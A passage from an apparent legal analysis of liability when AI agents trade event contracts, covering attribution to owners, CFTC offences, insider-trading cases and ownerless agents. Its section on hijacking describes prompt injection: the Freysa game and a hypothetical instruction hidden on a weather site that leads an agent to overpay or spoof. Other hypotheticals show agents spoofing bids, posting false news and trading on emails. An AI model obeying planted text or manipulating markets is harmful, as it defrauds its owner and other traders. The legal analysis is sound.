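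Courts had reached similar results long before. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held a car insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated after the customer's accident. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the court wrote. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

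CFTC staff seem to take the same view. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Advisory Cautions Firms to Remain Compliant When Deploying AI*, staff in four CFTC divisions advised that a firm using AI must still comply with all of the agency's rules, whether it built or bought the AI. The advisory is weak authority, since it does not bind courts and concerns regulated firms more than private customers. The Commission itself has not decided on an approach. In October 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

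The tool reading is the better one, but its obvious weakness is that tools do not make choices. The Restatement limits its statement about programs with the words "at present", and it dates from 2006, when trading software mostly followed rules that someone had written. The more an AI agent chooses for itself, the odder it sounds to call each order the owner's act.

The objection matters less because treating the AI agent as the owner's tool proves only that the owner committed the act. An owner whose AI agent exceeds a position limit has exceeded it, and that violation requires no guilty state of mind. If the offence requires intent, the CFTC must also prove the owner's intent, and it cannot attribute the AI agent's "intent" to the owner as it could an employee's.

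Another part of the CEA applies when the owner did intend the result. Under 7 U.S.C. 13c(a), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is responsible as a principal if the act would be a violation had that person or anyone else performed it directly. The provision does not require a human intermediary, so an owner who instructs an AI agent to trade against itself between two accounts cannot avoid liability on the ground that software placed the orders.

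The rule on legal agents still matters when several people are involved. If an employee sets up an AI agent to trade for a company, the AI agent is the employee's tool and the employee is the company's legal agent. The orders are the employee's acts, and 2(a)(1)(B) makes them the company's as well. Similarly, if a customer hires an outside firm to run an AI agent on their account, the firm may be an "other person acting for" the customer, who could then be liable for what the firm did within its mandate. Whether the firm owes the customer anything is a separate question about developers and sellers.

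The CEA also lets the CFTC pursue anyone who controls a person who has broken the law, if the controlling person acted in bad faith or knowingly induced the violation. An AI agent cannot be the controlled person, because the statute requires the violator to be a "person". The CFTC can use the provision against the head of a company that runs AI agents, but only if the company itself has broken the law.

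### Electronic agents in contract law

Contract law already covers contracts made by software. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to messages without an individual's review. Two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it or looked at the terms.

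The drafters used "electronic agent" to mean a tool, not a legal agent. Their commentary says that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, so nobody can attribute an electronic record to the machine instead of the person operating it. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened. A language-model agent that chooses its own trades already fits the definition, which does not require anyone to write the agent's rules in advance.

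UETA sometimes lets an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and the program gave them no chance to correct it. It doesn't give this relief to the owner of an AI agent that makes a mistake.

Kalshi's contracts are less straightforward because the Member Agreement and the Developer Agreement both choose New York law, and New York's electronic signatures statute has no matching provision on electronic agents. The federal E-SIGN Act applies in every state, but it does not specify when a program's action is "legally attributable" to a person. A New York court would have to fill the gap with common law, and the natural starting point is the Restatement's view of programs as instrumentalities.

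An AI agent's orders are easy to attribute to an owner who deliberately gave it a key. They are harder to attribute to an owner whose AI agent found a passport scan and opened an account unprompted. In agency law, someone who learns of an unauthorised act and accepts its benefits has ratified it, and is bound as if they had authorised it from the start. The doctrine presupposes a legal agent, so it does not strictly fit software, but a court would have little sympathy for an owner who kept the winnings and disowned the losses. An owner who discovered the account the same evening, stopped the AI agent and told Kalshi would have a much better case, but Kalshi could answer that the owner had supplied the passport, the bank access and a very open-ended goal.

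### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. This covers language models and learned trading strategies, but probably not a fixed algorithm that buys contracts priced below $0.55.

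The ban on arguing that the AI acted by itself removes only that defence. It creates no new liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, including intent if the claim is for fraud. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. An owner can often use evidence that the AI acted by itself to argue that no reasonable person would have expected the harm.

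AB 316, a California law, has almost no role in a CFTC enforcement case. The agency sues under a federal statute, and federal law determines the defences, even if the court is in San Francisco. The CFTC also doesn't need a plaintiff harmed by the AI, since it can penalise an unlawful order that caused no losses. AB 316 could matter in a private lawsuit under state law, such as a fraud suit by another trader against an owner in California. A dispute between a member and Kalshi would go to arbitration under New York law.

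The CFTC probably does not need a law like AB 316. If the AI agent is a tool, its owner cannot deny having placed an order by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The agent's autonomy can cast doubt on the owner's intent, but AB 316 would not stop an owner from disputing intent even if it applied.

### When an outsider hijacks the AI agent

Strangers can steer a language-model agent through the text it reads, a technique that security researchers call "prompt injection". In November 2024, players of a public game called Freysa paid to send messages to an AI agent instructed never to release its funds. On the 482nd attempt, a player got it to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The game invited players to try this, but on an exchange the same technique would be an attack.

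Suppose an owner deposits $2,000 at Kalshi and tells an AI agent to trade weather contracts. An outsider finds a thinly traded contract on an event with a 10% chance of happening and offers to sell 2,000 Yes contracts at $0.90. The outsider then hides an instruction on a weather website for trading software to buy that contract immediately. The AI agent reads the instruction and pays $1,800 for contracts worth about $200. Before fees, the outsider gains an average of $1,600 at the owner's expense.

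The outsider trades with the AI agent instead of emptying the account because withdrawals are difficult. Under the Member Agreement, money deposited by bank transfer can be withdrawn only to the bank account it came from for 90 days. This restriction doesn't cover money lost in a trade. But the attack works only in a thin market, because Kalshi fills each order at the best available price, so the agent would buy any cheaper offers from other traders before reaching the outsider's.

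The owner bears the loss, even though the outsider never saw the key. Kalshi accepted the order, so Rule 5.4 applies, and clause 4.2 covers all use of the API login, authorised or not. Rule 5.7 lets a trader dispute an order, but Kalshi checks only whether its own system handled the order correctly, which it did here.

Kalshi can also cancel trades in "extraordinary circumstances". Its *Trade Cancellation Rule Update* (2025) clarified what the exchange regards as extraordinary and introduced a cost for members who request a review. The owner would have to persuade Kalshi quickly that a hijacking qualifies, because the outsider may already have sold the position to someone innocent. Suing Kalshi is even less promising, because the Member Agreement excludes liability for trading losses and the Developer Agreement caps Kalshi's total liability at $50.

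The usual consumer protections would not help much either. Federal rules limit what bank customers lose when a thief uses their card, but they exclude transfers made mainly to buy securities or commodities that the SEC or CFTC regulates, a category that probably includes event contracts. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers customers of failed stockbrokers but, as Finder explains, does not insure anyone against a bad trade.

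An owner can limit losses beforehand by restricting how much money the AI agent can reach. Kalshi's API allows a key that works for only one subaccount, so an owner with $20,000 at the exchange can expose $2,000 to the AI agent and keep the rest out of its reach. On Robinhood, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a customer's AI agent can trade only in a dedicated account, with money that the customer has put there. An ordinary event contract cannot lose more than its price, so a hijacker can take no more through trading than the balance that the AI agent can reach, unless the AI agent is able to deposit more.

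The owner can also pursue the outsider, who has very likely committed wire fraud. Trading on Kalshi is anonymous, so the owner cannot see who sold the contracts, but Kalshi can, and it may freeze the seller's account. An owner whose AI agent simply made a mistake is worse placed, because there is no fraudster to sue. In February 2026, according to Finder, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on X a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account. The recipient had not tricked anyone into sending the money.

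A hijacker may want the AI agent to break the law rather than just lose money, which is not an offence. The hijacker could plant text that makes the agent place and cancel large orders to move the price, while using another account to trade on the false signal. In the exchange's records, this would look like spoofing by the owner.

If the offence requires intent, the owner has not committed it, because the owner did not intend it. The outsider "willfully caused" the orders and is therefore responsible under 7 U.S.C. 13c(a) as if they had placed the orders themselves. The outsider's use of the owner's software as an innocent instrument is no more of an obstacle for the CFTC than the use of an innocent human messenger would be.

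The owner is harder to defend when a violation does not depend on intent. If the planted text causes the AI agent to exceed a position limit, the account has exceeded the limit. The owner could argue that the outsider was using the tool at the time, just as a thief is the driver of a stolen car. That argument has some force under the CEA but very little under Kalshi's rules, which attach responsibility to the account. Kalshi could also discipline the owner for inadequate controls. Its Member Agreement requires members to protect their systems at least to the usual industry standard, which rises as defences against prompt injection become common.

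The owner's response to an attack can affect whether the AI agent's orders are attributed to them. An owner who sees strange orders on Monday but leaves the agent running until Friday can't claim ignorance of Thursday's trades. Rule 5.2 requires a member to notify Kalshi immediately if an unauthorised person has obtained the password. Read strictly, the rule does not cover an attack through planted text, because nobody has obtained the password. Reporting the attack anyway, and keeping the text that caused it, would help the owner be believed later.

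### When no owner can be found

An AI agent trading on Kalshi always has an account holder, even if the name on the account is stolen or rented. An ownerless agent is more likely to trade from a cryptocurrency wallet, where a secret key controls the money and nobody has to give a name. Its creator might be hiding or dead, or might have handed control to a crowd.

The CFTC has already won a case against a group that ran trading software by vote. The company bZeroX ran blockchain software that let the public trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money, but it lacked the licences that the CEA requires. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members hold digital tokens and vote on how to run the software. Kistner had told the community that the founders would be unable to do anything when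 regulators came, because they would have given it all away.

In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO in federal court in San Francisco. It accused the DAO of offering the leveraged trades illegally, acting as an unregistered futures broker and failing to check customers' identities. It argued that the token holders who voted on how to run the software had formed an unincorporated association, which can be sued even if nobody registered it. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, objecting that the CEA gave the agency no basis for making people liable for voting.

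The DAO had no address, so the CFTC submitted the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups argued that this was not valid service. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to also serve at least one identifiable token holder, and it served Bean and Kistner. In December 2022, Orrick held that service was complete and that the DAO could be sued as an association under California law.

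Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, holding that the DAO was a "person" under the CEA. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration, and ordered the website shut down.

The case shows that a group can be held liable even if it has no office and runs on software. It is much less useful for judging an AI agent with nobody behind it. The CEA lists associations as persons, and the association in this case consisted of people who had voted, including two founders whom the CFTC could find in the United States. The defendant never appeared, so the judge accepted the CFTC's factual allegations. The decision also does not bind other courts.

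An AI agent fits the precedent if a group runs it. The crypto project ai16z, launched in 2024, sold tokens in a fund that an AI agent was supposed to manage. If token holders vote on such an agent's strategy, the CFTC could treat them as an association and serve whichever members it can identify. In a private case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another San Francisco judge went further and allowed a claim that large investors in a DAO were its general partners, which would make them personally liable for its debts. But an association needs at least two people with a common purpose, so if one programmer funds an AI agent, starts it and disappears, there is no group to sue.

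An AI agent's owner often leaves traces, because the agent needs a computer to run on and usually a paid connection to a language model. The companies that supply these have billing records, which the CFTC can subpoena if the companies are in the United States. Owners are much harder to trace if they run a freely downloadable model on rented foreign servers and pay in cryptocurrency.

Offshore exchanges are also beyond some of the CFTC's powers. The agency can act against an operator with a presence in the United States, as it did in January 2022, when Polymarket agreed to pay $1.4 million for offering event contracts without a licence. Polymarket then closed its offshore market to Americans. Payment analysis can link several wallets to one person, as it did with the French trader Théo's accounts on that market, but it cannot identify the person.

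Even if the person behind an AI agent is identified, US law may not apply to them. The CEA's rules on swaps apply abroad only to activities with a "direct and significant" connection to US commerce, or to attempts to evade the law. In *Prime International Trading v. BP* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York dismissed private manipulation claims under the CEA because the conduct was predominantly foreign. The CFTC probably could not punish an owner in Paris whose AI agent manipulates a contract on a French election on an offshore exchange closed to Americans.

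The money is sometimes easier to reach than the owner. Polymarket's offshore traders have staked USDC, a token worth a dollar and issued by the American company Circle, which can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Federal prosecutors can also seek forfeiture of the proceeds of a crime by suing the property itself. In June 2025 they filed such a case over about $225 million in another dollar token, which they had traced to investment scams. Such a case does not require a conviction, but it does require evidence of a crime, and there may have been no crime if an AI agent broke a rule without anyone intending it.

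Courts also do not treat all software as somebody's property. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency and ran partly on code that nobody could alter or switch off. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held that this code was not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control it. Today's AI agents are different, since whoever pays for the server can turn them off. But someone could put a trading strategy and its funds into similarly unchangeable code, and then nobody could carry out a court order against it.

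## Matching the conduct to a CFTC prohibition

Once an order counts as the owner's act, the CFTC has to show which rule it broke. The CEA sets out separate offences rather than banning unfair trading in general. The same order can be illegal under one but not another, mostly because they require different states of mind.

### The offences and what each one requires

The CFTC's enforcement staff reminded traders of the main offences in a 25 February 2026 advisory. Baker McKenzie groups them into insider trading, prearranged and wash trades, disruptive trading, and fraud and manipulation. The table breaks these groups down.

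| Offence | Provision | What the trader must have done | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-based manipulation | CEA 6(c)(1), Rule 180.1 | Used a deceptive scheme or a materially false statement in connection with a swap, a future or a commodity sale | Intent or recklessness |
| Price manipulation | CEA 6(c)(3), Rule 180.2; 9(a)(2) if criminal | Had the ability to influence the price, and caused an artificial one | Specific intent to cause an artificial price |
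| Attempted price manipulation | The same | Taken a step towards it | The same |
| Spoofing | CEA 4c(a)(5)(C) | Posted a bid or offer | Intent, when posting it, to cancel before it trades |
| Violating bids and offers | CEA 4c(a)(5)(A) | Bought above the lowest offer or sold below the highest bid | None |
| Disrupting the close | CEA 4c(a)(5)(B) | Disregarded orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
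| Wash trade | CEA 4c(a)(1) and (2) | Bought and sold the same contract so that the trades cancelled out | Intent to avoid real market risk |
| False report | CEA 6(c)(1)(A) and 9(a)(2) | Sent a false report about market conditions that tends to affect a commodity's price | Knowledge; recklessness is enough under 6(c)(1)(A) |
| Trading on misappropriated information | CEA 6(c)(1), Rule 180.1 | Traded on important nonpublic information, or passed it on, in breach of a duty to its source | Intent or recklessness |
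| Trading on government information | CEA 4c(a)(3) and (4) | Used undisclosed federal information from a government job, a leak or a theft | Knowledge for leaks; knowledge or recklessness for theft |

A wilful violation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

The first offence is the broadest. Congress created it in 2010, taking the wording from the main anti-fraud provision for shares. Rule 180.1, quoted by Kalbag and colleagues, covers anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses a scheme to defraud. The CFTC treats conduct as reckless if it departs so far from ordinary care that the person can hardly have been unaware of what they were doing, so an owner can be careless without being reckless. The agency has to show deceit, but not that the price moved. In *CFTC v. Kraft* (2015), a federal judge in Chicago held that the provision covers only fraudulent conduct.

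Withholding information is usually not deceit. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) points out that under Rule 180.1(b), a trader need not disclose nonpublic information that might matter to the price unless something they have already said would be misleading without it.

Price manipulation does not require a lie, but it is harder to prove. The CFTC and the courts apply a four-part test:

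1. The trader had the ability to influence the price.
2. The price was artificial, meaning that it did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. The trader caused the artificial price.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

For an attempt, the CFTC needs only the intent and some act towards carrying it out.

The agency failed this test in *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018). Donald Wilson's trading firm, DRW, held a large position in a little-traded interest-rate future. The exchange calculated the future's daily settlement price partly from bids posted shortly before the close, and DRW repeatedly posted bids that raised this price in its own favour. The CFTC argued that bidding to raise the price was enough. After a trial, Judge Richard Sullivan disagreed. DRW believed the contract was worth more than its bids and would have honoured any that were accepted, so the CFTC had not shown that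 the price was artificial. The owner of an AI agent has the same defence if the agent raises a price with genuine bids no higher than its model's estimate of the contract's value.

In a spoofing case, the CFTC has to show that the trader intended to cancel the bids before they were filled. It does not have to prove that the bids misled anyone or moved the price. But recklessness is not enough, as the agency accepted in 2013 guidance, because honest traders routinely cancel orders. A market maker may lawfully cancel nearly every order it posts as news arrives, provided it was willing to trade when it posted them.

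The other two disruptive practices matter less on these exchanges. A trader can hardly buy above the lowest offer by accident, because Kalshi fills each order at the best available price. The rule on the closing period protects the prices that exchanges use for settlement, but an event contract's final payout depends on the event's outcome.

Wash trades can be harder to recognise with event contracts, because there are two ways to make one. An owner can sell Yes contracts from one account to another, or buy Yes at $0.40 in one account and No at $0.60 in the other. In the second case, the pair costs $1 and pays $1 whatever happens, so the owner takes no risk but creates the appearance of trading. Two AI agents with the same owner might also trade with each other by chance, because one's strategy is to buy when the other's is to sell. That is not a wash trade under the CEA, since nobody meant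 to avoid risk. The owner's legal position gets worse if they notice the pattern and let it continue.

### A worked example

An AI agent has bought 2,000 Yes contracts on a Senate vote at $0.40 each, for $800. Trading is quiet. Other traders are bidding for 1,000 contracts at $0.39 and offering 1,000 at $0.41. The agent posts bids for 20,000 contracts at $0.40, all of which it will cancel. The sellers at $0.41 suspect that someone has news and withdraw their offers. The agent then raises its bids in steps to $0.45. Another trader, afraid of missing out, bids $0.46 for 2,000 contracts. The agent sells its 2,000 to that trader and cancels all its bids. It has gained $0.06 on each contract, or $120 before fees.

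The $120 is small compared with the risk. If someone had sold the AI agent 20,000 contracts at $0.45 while they were still worth $0.40, the agent would have lost $1,000. The plan is profitable on average only if the chance of this is below 12%. Fees reduce the margin further. At the top rate on Kalshi's petrol market, $1.75 per 100 contracts, buying and selling 2,000 contracts costs $70. A trader who does not want the 20,000 contracts therefore has to cancel the order quickly, which investigators look for.

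**Spoofing** fits the conduct best, because the AI agent posted bids on a licensed exchange and cancelled them before they traded. If the owner had told it to "show big bids, sell into the rise, then pull them", the CFTC would have everything it needs to prove the offence. Spoofing doesn't require the price to move. If the owner had asked only for profit and the agent had used the tactic as part of a learned strategy, the CFTC would still have to prove somebody's intent.

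**Fraud-based manipulation** fits too, because the bids gave a false impression of demand. In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the wire fraud convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders who had spoofed gold and silver futures, rejecting the defense that a bid cannot be a lie if anyone could have accepted it. The same reasoning should apply under Rule 180.1, where recklessness is enough.

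**Price manipulation** is harder to prove. The AI agent's bids were 20 times as large as everyone else's combined, so the agent could influence the price. If the price fell back to $0.40 once the bids disappeared, that would suggest $0.46 was artificial and the bids had caused it. But if a senator had announced a change of vote in the same minute, the CFTC would have to separate the effect of the news from that of the bids. A charge of attempted manipulation avoids this problem, but the CFTC would still have to prove intent.

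The sale at $0.46 was not a **wash trade**, because the buyer was a stranger who took on real risk. If the buyer had been the owner's second account, the sale could have been a wash trade. The owner would have made no overall profit, but the sale would have put a false price on the public record.

**The remaining offences** do not apply. The AI agent sold at the highest bid and sent no report. It used no confidential information.

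### What thin order books change

In a busy market, the same bids would have had little effect. If other traders had been bidding for 500,000 contracts, another 20,000 would have raised visible demand by 4%. Many event contracts trade much less than that, so an owner with a few thousand dollars can move the price.

Thin trading makes it easier for the CFTC to prove that a trader could move the price and did so. But it makes artificiality and intent harder to prove, because honest orders also move the price. An honest trader who wants 5,000 contracts may have to pay $0.41 for the first thousand and $0.46 for the last. On a chart, this looks much like a deliberate attempt to push up the price. The cancelled bids make the worked example suspicious, since an honest buyer would have kept the contracts.

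To profit from an artificial price, a trader has to sell before the event is settled. But some traders may want to move the price for another reason, such as making a candidate look more popular. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, one trader on the Irish prediction market Intrade accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied the trades and considered manipulation a possible motive. The four-part test doesn't require a profit, so such a trader could still be liable if the CFTC proved intent.

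### Changing the event or the report of it

A trader can also change the outcome that determines what a contract pays, rather than manipulate its price. A wheat trader cannot easily change the harvest, but many event contracts depend on what one person does or says. In a March 2026 speech, David Miller, the CFTC's director of enforcement, gave the example of an athlete who injures another player to collect on a contract. The speech is an appendix to Selig's *Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig* (2026).

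A trader can sometimes win a contract by changing the report of an event rather than the event itself. A contract names the source that decides it, such as a weather station, a government website or a news organisation, and pays according to what that source publishes. In November 2025, an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine appeared to show a Russian advance while Polymarket's offshore market was using the map to settle a contract on the fighting. The institute later removed the edit. Someone who falsifies such a source to win a contract deceives the people on the other side of it, so Rule 180.1 clearly applies.

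The law is less clear if the event really happens. Suppose a contract pays if a podcast guest says the word "recession". An AI agent buys 5,000 Yes contracts at $0.10, for $500, then pays the guest $1,000 to say it. The guest says the word, the contracts pay $5,000, and the agent's owner makes a profit of $3,500.

A false statement is hard to find here, since the guest did say the word and the contract promised to pay $1 if that happened. The CFTC could argue that the secret payment was a scheme to defraud, because other traders believed they were betting on an ordinary conversation. The owner would reply that Rule 180.1(b) generally lets traders keep quiet about what they know. A price manipulation charge has a similar weakness, because the price went to $1 as it normally does when the event happens. I expect the CFTC would bring such a case anyway, but the outcome is hard to predict.

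The case is stronger if the person who takes the money violates someone's trust. Bribing an athlete to influence a game is a separate federal crime, as is bribing a federal official. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers under fraud and sports bribery laws with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. The gamblers bet with sportsbooks, but the same laws would have applied if they had used event contracts.

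Kalshi's rulebook bars anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence" (quoted in Jacobs, McKay and Salley, 2026, *Any Bets on Who Will Regulate Prediction Markets?*). Under that wording, the owner broke the rule if the payment gave them any influence over the guest, whether or not federal law forbids the payment.

### An AI agent that posts false news

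An AI agent with access to a social media account can move a price without placing an order. For example, it might hold 5,000 No contracts on a governor's re-election, bought at $0.30 each, and falsely post that the governor has dropped out. If the price of No rises to $0.50 before anyone checks the claim and the agent sells, it makes $1,000.

If the owner ordered the post knowing it was false, the conduct is fraud-based manipulation, because the owner used a false statement about an important fact to profit from a contract. It is probably also price manipulation, because an invented story is not a legitimate source of demand.

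The offence of false reporting is less certain to apply, because it covers reports that affect the price of a "commodity". The CEA's definitions extend that term beyond goods such as wheat and oil to an "occurrence" that has economic consequences and that the parties to the contract cannot control. An election could therefore be a commodity, and a false story about one could be a false report.

Language models also produce false statements by mistake. An AI agent may read a rumour that the governor is "considering" withdrawing and post that the governor has withdrawn. If the owner neither knew nor suspected that this might happen, the mistake is not fraud, even though the owner made $1,000 from it. The owner is more exposed if the agent's earlier posts were also wrong and the owner let it go on posting about contracts it held. That could be reckless, which is enough under Rule 180.1, but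 price manipulation requires specific intent. The safest course is not to let trading software post in public.

### When confidential information is off limits

Insider trading law for event contracts is narrower than many traders assume. Under the approach in Miller's speech, the CFTC must prove that a trader had important nonpublic information, used it or passed it on in breach of a duty of trust to its source, and did so with the required state of mind. Willkie stresses that the information must belong to someone else and that the trader must breach a duty to that person.

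The duty matters because derivatives exist partly so that businesses can trade on what they know about themselves. Miller gave the example of a farm cooperative that notices problems with its harvest and wants to hedge. That information is private, but the cooperative owns it and betrays nobody by using it.

Employees are in a different position. The CFTC brought its first insider trading case under the 2010 law in 2015, against Arya Motazedi, a gasoline trader who used his employer's trading plans for his own account. According to Jacobs and colleagues, in 2020 the agency brought cases against people who got confidential information from others, involving information passed to a broker and bought with bribes. The CFTC also treats information "obtained through fraud or deception" as misappropriated, even if the trader owed the source no duty.

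An additional rule, known as the Eddie Murphy rule, forbids federal employees to trade for personal gain on undisclosed information from their jobs. The name comes from the film *Trading Places*, in which Murphy's character makes a fortune from a stolen crop report. The rule also covers outsiders who knowingly trade on a leak or steal the information themselves.

Proving that information was material can be difficult. In Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Policing Will Test Insider Trading Law Limits* (2026), the lawyer Alison Anderson points out that hundreds of soldiers and contractors may know something about a coming military strike. She argues that it is hard to say whose information is material unless they know the exact time of the strike.

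### The cases brought in 2026

The February advisory followed two Kalshi disciplinary cases that Jacobs and colleagues describe. A video editor for a popular YouTuber had won about $4,000 on contracts about the contents of future videos. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and banned him for two years. It also fined a long-shot candidate for governor of California $2,200 and banned him for five years, after he posted on Twitter that he would bet on himself. Katten observes that traders in such cases either know the outcome early or can control it. The CFTC's staff said it could pursue such conduct itself, but did not announce charges against either man.

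The first federal charges came in April, when Manhattan prosecutors and the CFTC accused Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army special forces sergeant, of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while helping to plan it. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), he allegedly used location-hiding software to reach Polymarket's offshore market, spent about $33,934 on contracts and made more than $400,000. The CFTC's announcement, published by Mondo Visione, calls the case its first over insider trading in event contracts and its first use of the Eddie Murphy rule.

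In August the CFTC settled with Gabriel Perez, who had operated the White House teleprompter. He had seen President Trump's speeches in advance and traded Kalshi contracts on which words they would contain, according to Renshaw. He agreed to repay $107,539 in profits, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years. The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026) reports that the CFTC reduced the penalty for "exemplary cooperation".

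More cases may follow. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a September case against a KPMG employee. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

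None of these cases appears to have involved an AI agent, but an editor or a sergeant who had told an AI agent which contracts to buy would have been in the same position. Baker McKenzie expects the CFTC to leave most small retail cases to the exchanges, so the owner of an AI agent that makes $4,000 improperly is more likely to face action from Kalshi than from the government.

### The Van Dyke trial and the meaning of "swap"

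Van Dyke's trial opened in Manhattan on 8 December 2026. He has pleaded not guilty to five charges, including commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information. The prosecutor told the jury that Van Dyke had "breached the trust the Army placed in him", according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). His lawyer replied that Van Dyke had not used secret information and had placed the bets before anyone gave the order to seize Maduro.

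The defence also argues that the contracts were bets, not swaps. At a hearing in October, a defence lawyer argued that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. Prosecutors had argued that the contracts were "inherently economic" and so would be swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

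Garnett refused to dismiss the case but left the question for trial. The answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). She also barred Van Dyke's lawyer from telling jurors that he has a defence to insider trading because he kept his nondisclosure agreements. The lawyer had stressed that Van Dyke never revealed the operation to anyone, but misappropriation includes using a secret for oneself.

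An acquittal on the swap question would not bind other courts, but it would encourage defendants who trade event contracts. Those who trade contracts on games already have some support. *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that another ruling from the Manhattan federal court, in November, held that the sports contracts of Novig, a prediction market, are not swaps. The CFTC's proposal to write event contracts into the definition of a swap is unlikely to help prosecutors with trades made before it takes effect.

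Some of the offences depend on this question more than others. The wash trade provision covers futures, options and swaps, so it would probably not apply to a contract that is none of these. The spoofing provision covers "any trading, practice, or conduct" under the rules of a licensed exchange. On that wording, the CFTC could still pursue the AI agent in the worked example even if the contract were on a football game and a court had ruled that it was not a swap. Prosecutors cannot rely on that wording against Van Dyke, because he allegedly traded on an unlicensed offshore market.

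### When an AI agent reads its owner's email

Many owners give an AI agent access to their email to make it more useful. Suppose an owner works for a phone maker, and a message in the owner's inbox mentions that the company has postponed its next model. The agent reads the message and buys 1,000 No contracts, at $0.30 each, on whether the model will launch by March. The company doesn't launch it by then, and the owner gains $700.

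Miller used almost this example in his speech, saying that trading on the expected date of a product release could break the law. The date belongs to the employer, and the AI agent's owner very likely promised to keep it confidential. If the owner told the agent to search the inbox for anything that could help it trade, the owner has probably misappropriated the information. If the owner connected the inbox so that the agent could manage a calendar, and knew nothing about the message or the trade, the employer's secret has still produced a profit, but the CFTC would struggle to show that the owner acted knowingly or recklessly.

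The source of the information can change the result:

- **The owner's own business.** If the owner owns the phone company and made the decision to postpone, federal law generally allows the trade, because the owner is using their own information. Kalshi's rule against traders with influence still forbids it.
- **A tip from a friend.** If a friend at the phone company leaks the date in return for some benefit, the owner can be liable for trading on it if they knew, or should have known, that it was a leak.
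- **A misdirected message.** If a stranger sends the date to the wrong address, the owner usually owes the stranger no duty and has deceived nobody. Trading on it is probably not misappropriation, unless the owner had agreed to keep such messages confidential.
- **Another customer's inbox.** If a company runs AI agents for many people and uses what it reads in one customer's email to trade for the others, it has very likely misappropriated the first customer's information.

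An AI agent can also look for information beyond the inbox. Collecting public web pages is lawful research under the CEA, even if few people know they exist. Posing as an employee to get a password is different because it is deception. Breaking in without lying to anyone is a borderline case. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), which concerned share trading, a federal appeals court in New York suggested that a hacker who only exploits a weakness in software may be committing theft but not fraud. The distinction between theft and fraud matters less for federal government information, because the Eddie Murphy rule covers anyone who steals it "by any means whatsoever".

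Kalshi's rule is much stricter than federal law. It defines an insider as anyone who "has access to or is in a position to have access to" important nonpublic information, and forbids insiders from trading contracts about that information. The phone maker's employee meets this definition as soon as the message arrives, even if neither the employee nor the AI agent ever opens it. Keeping the agent out of the work inbox would help the employee defend against a federal fraud charge, but under Kalshi's rule the employee would also have to block the agent from trading contracts about their employer.

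## Finding out how the AI agent came to trade as it did

In the Senate vote example, an investigator can see from the exchange's records which bids the AI agent posted and cancelled, but not why. There are four possible explanations, and which one is true matters because most of the offences require a guilty state of mind.

| Explanation | Where to look | What to change in a re-run |
|---|---|---|
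| The owner instructed it | Prompts, approved strategies, messages to the AI agent | Delete the instruction |
| The design made it likely | Reward settings, training environment, order limits, tests before launch | Change the setting or add a limit |
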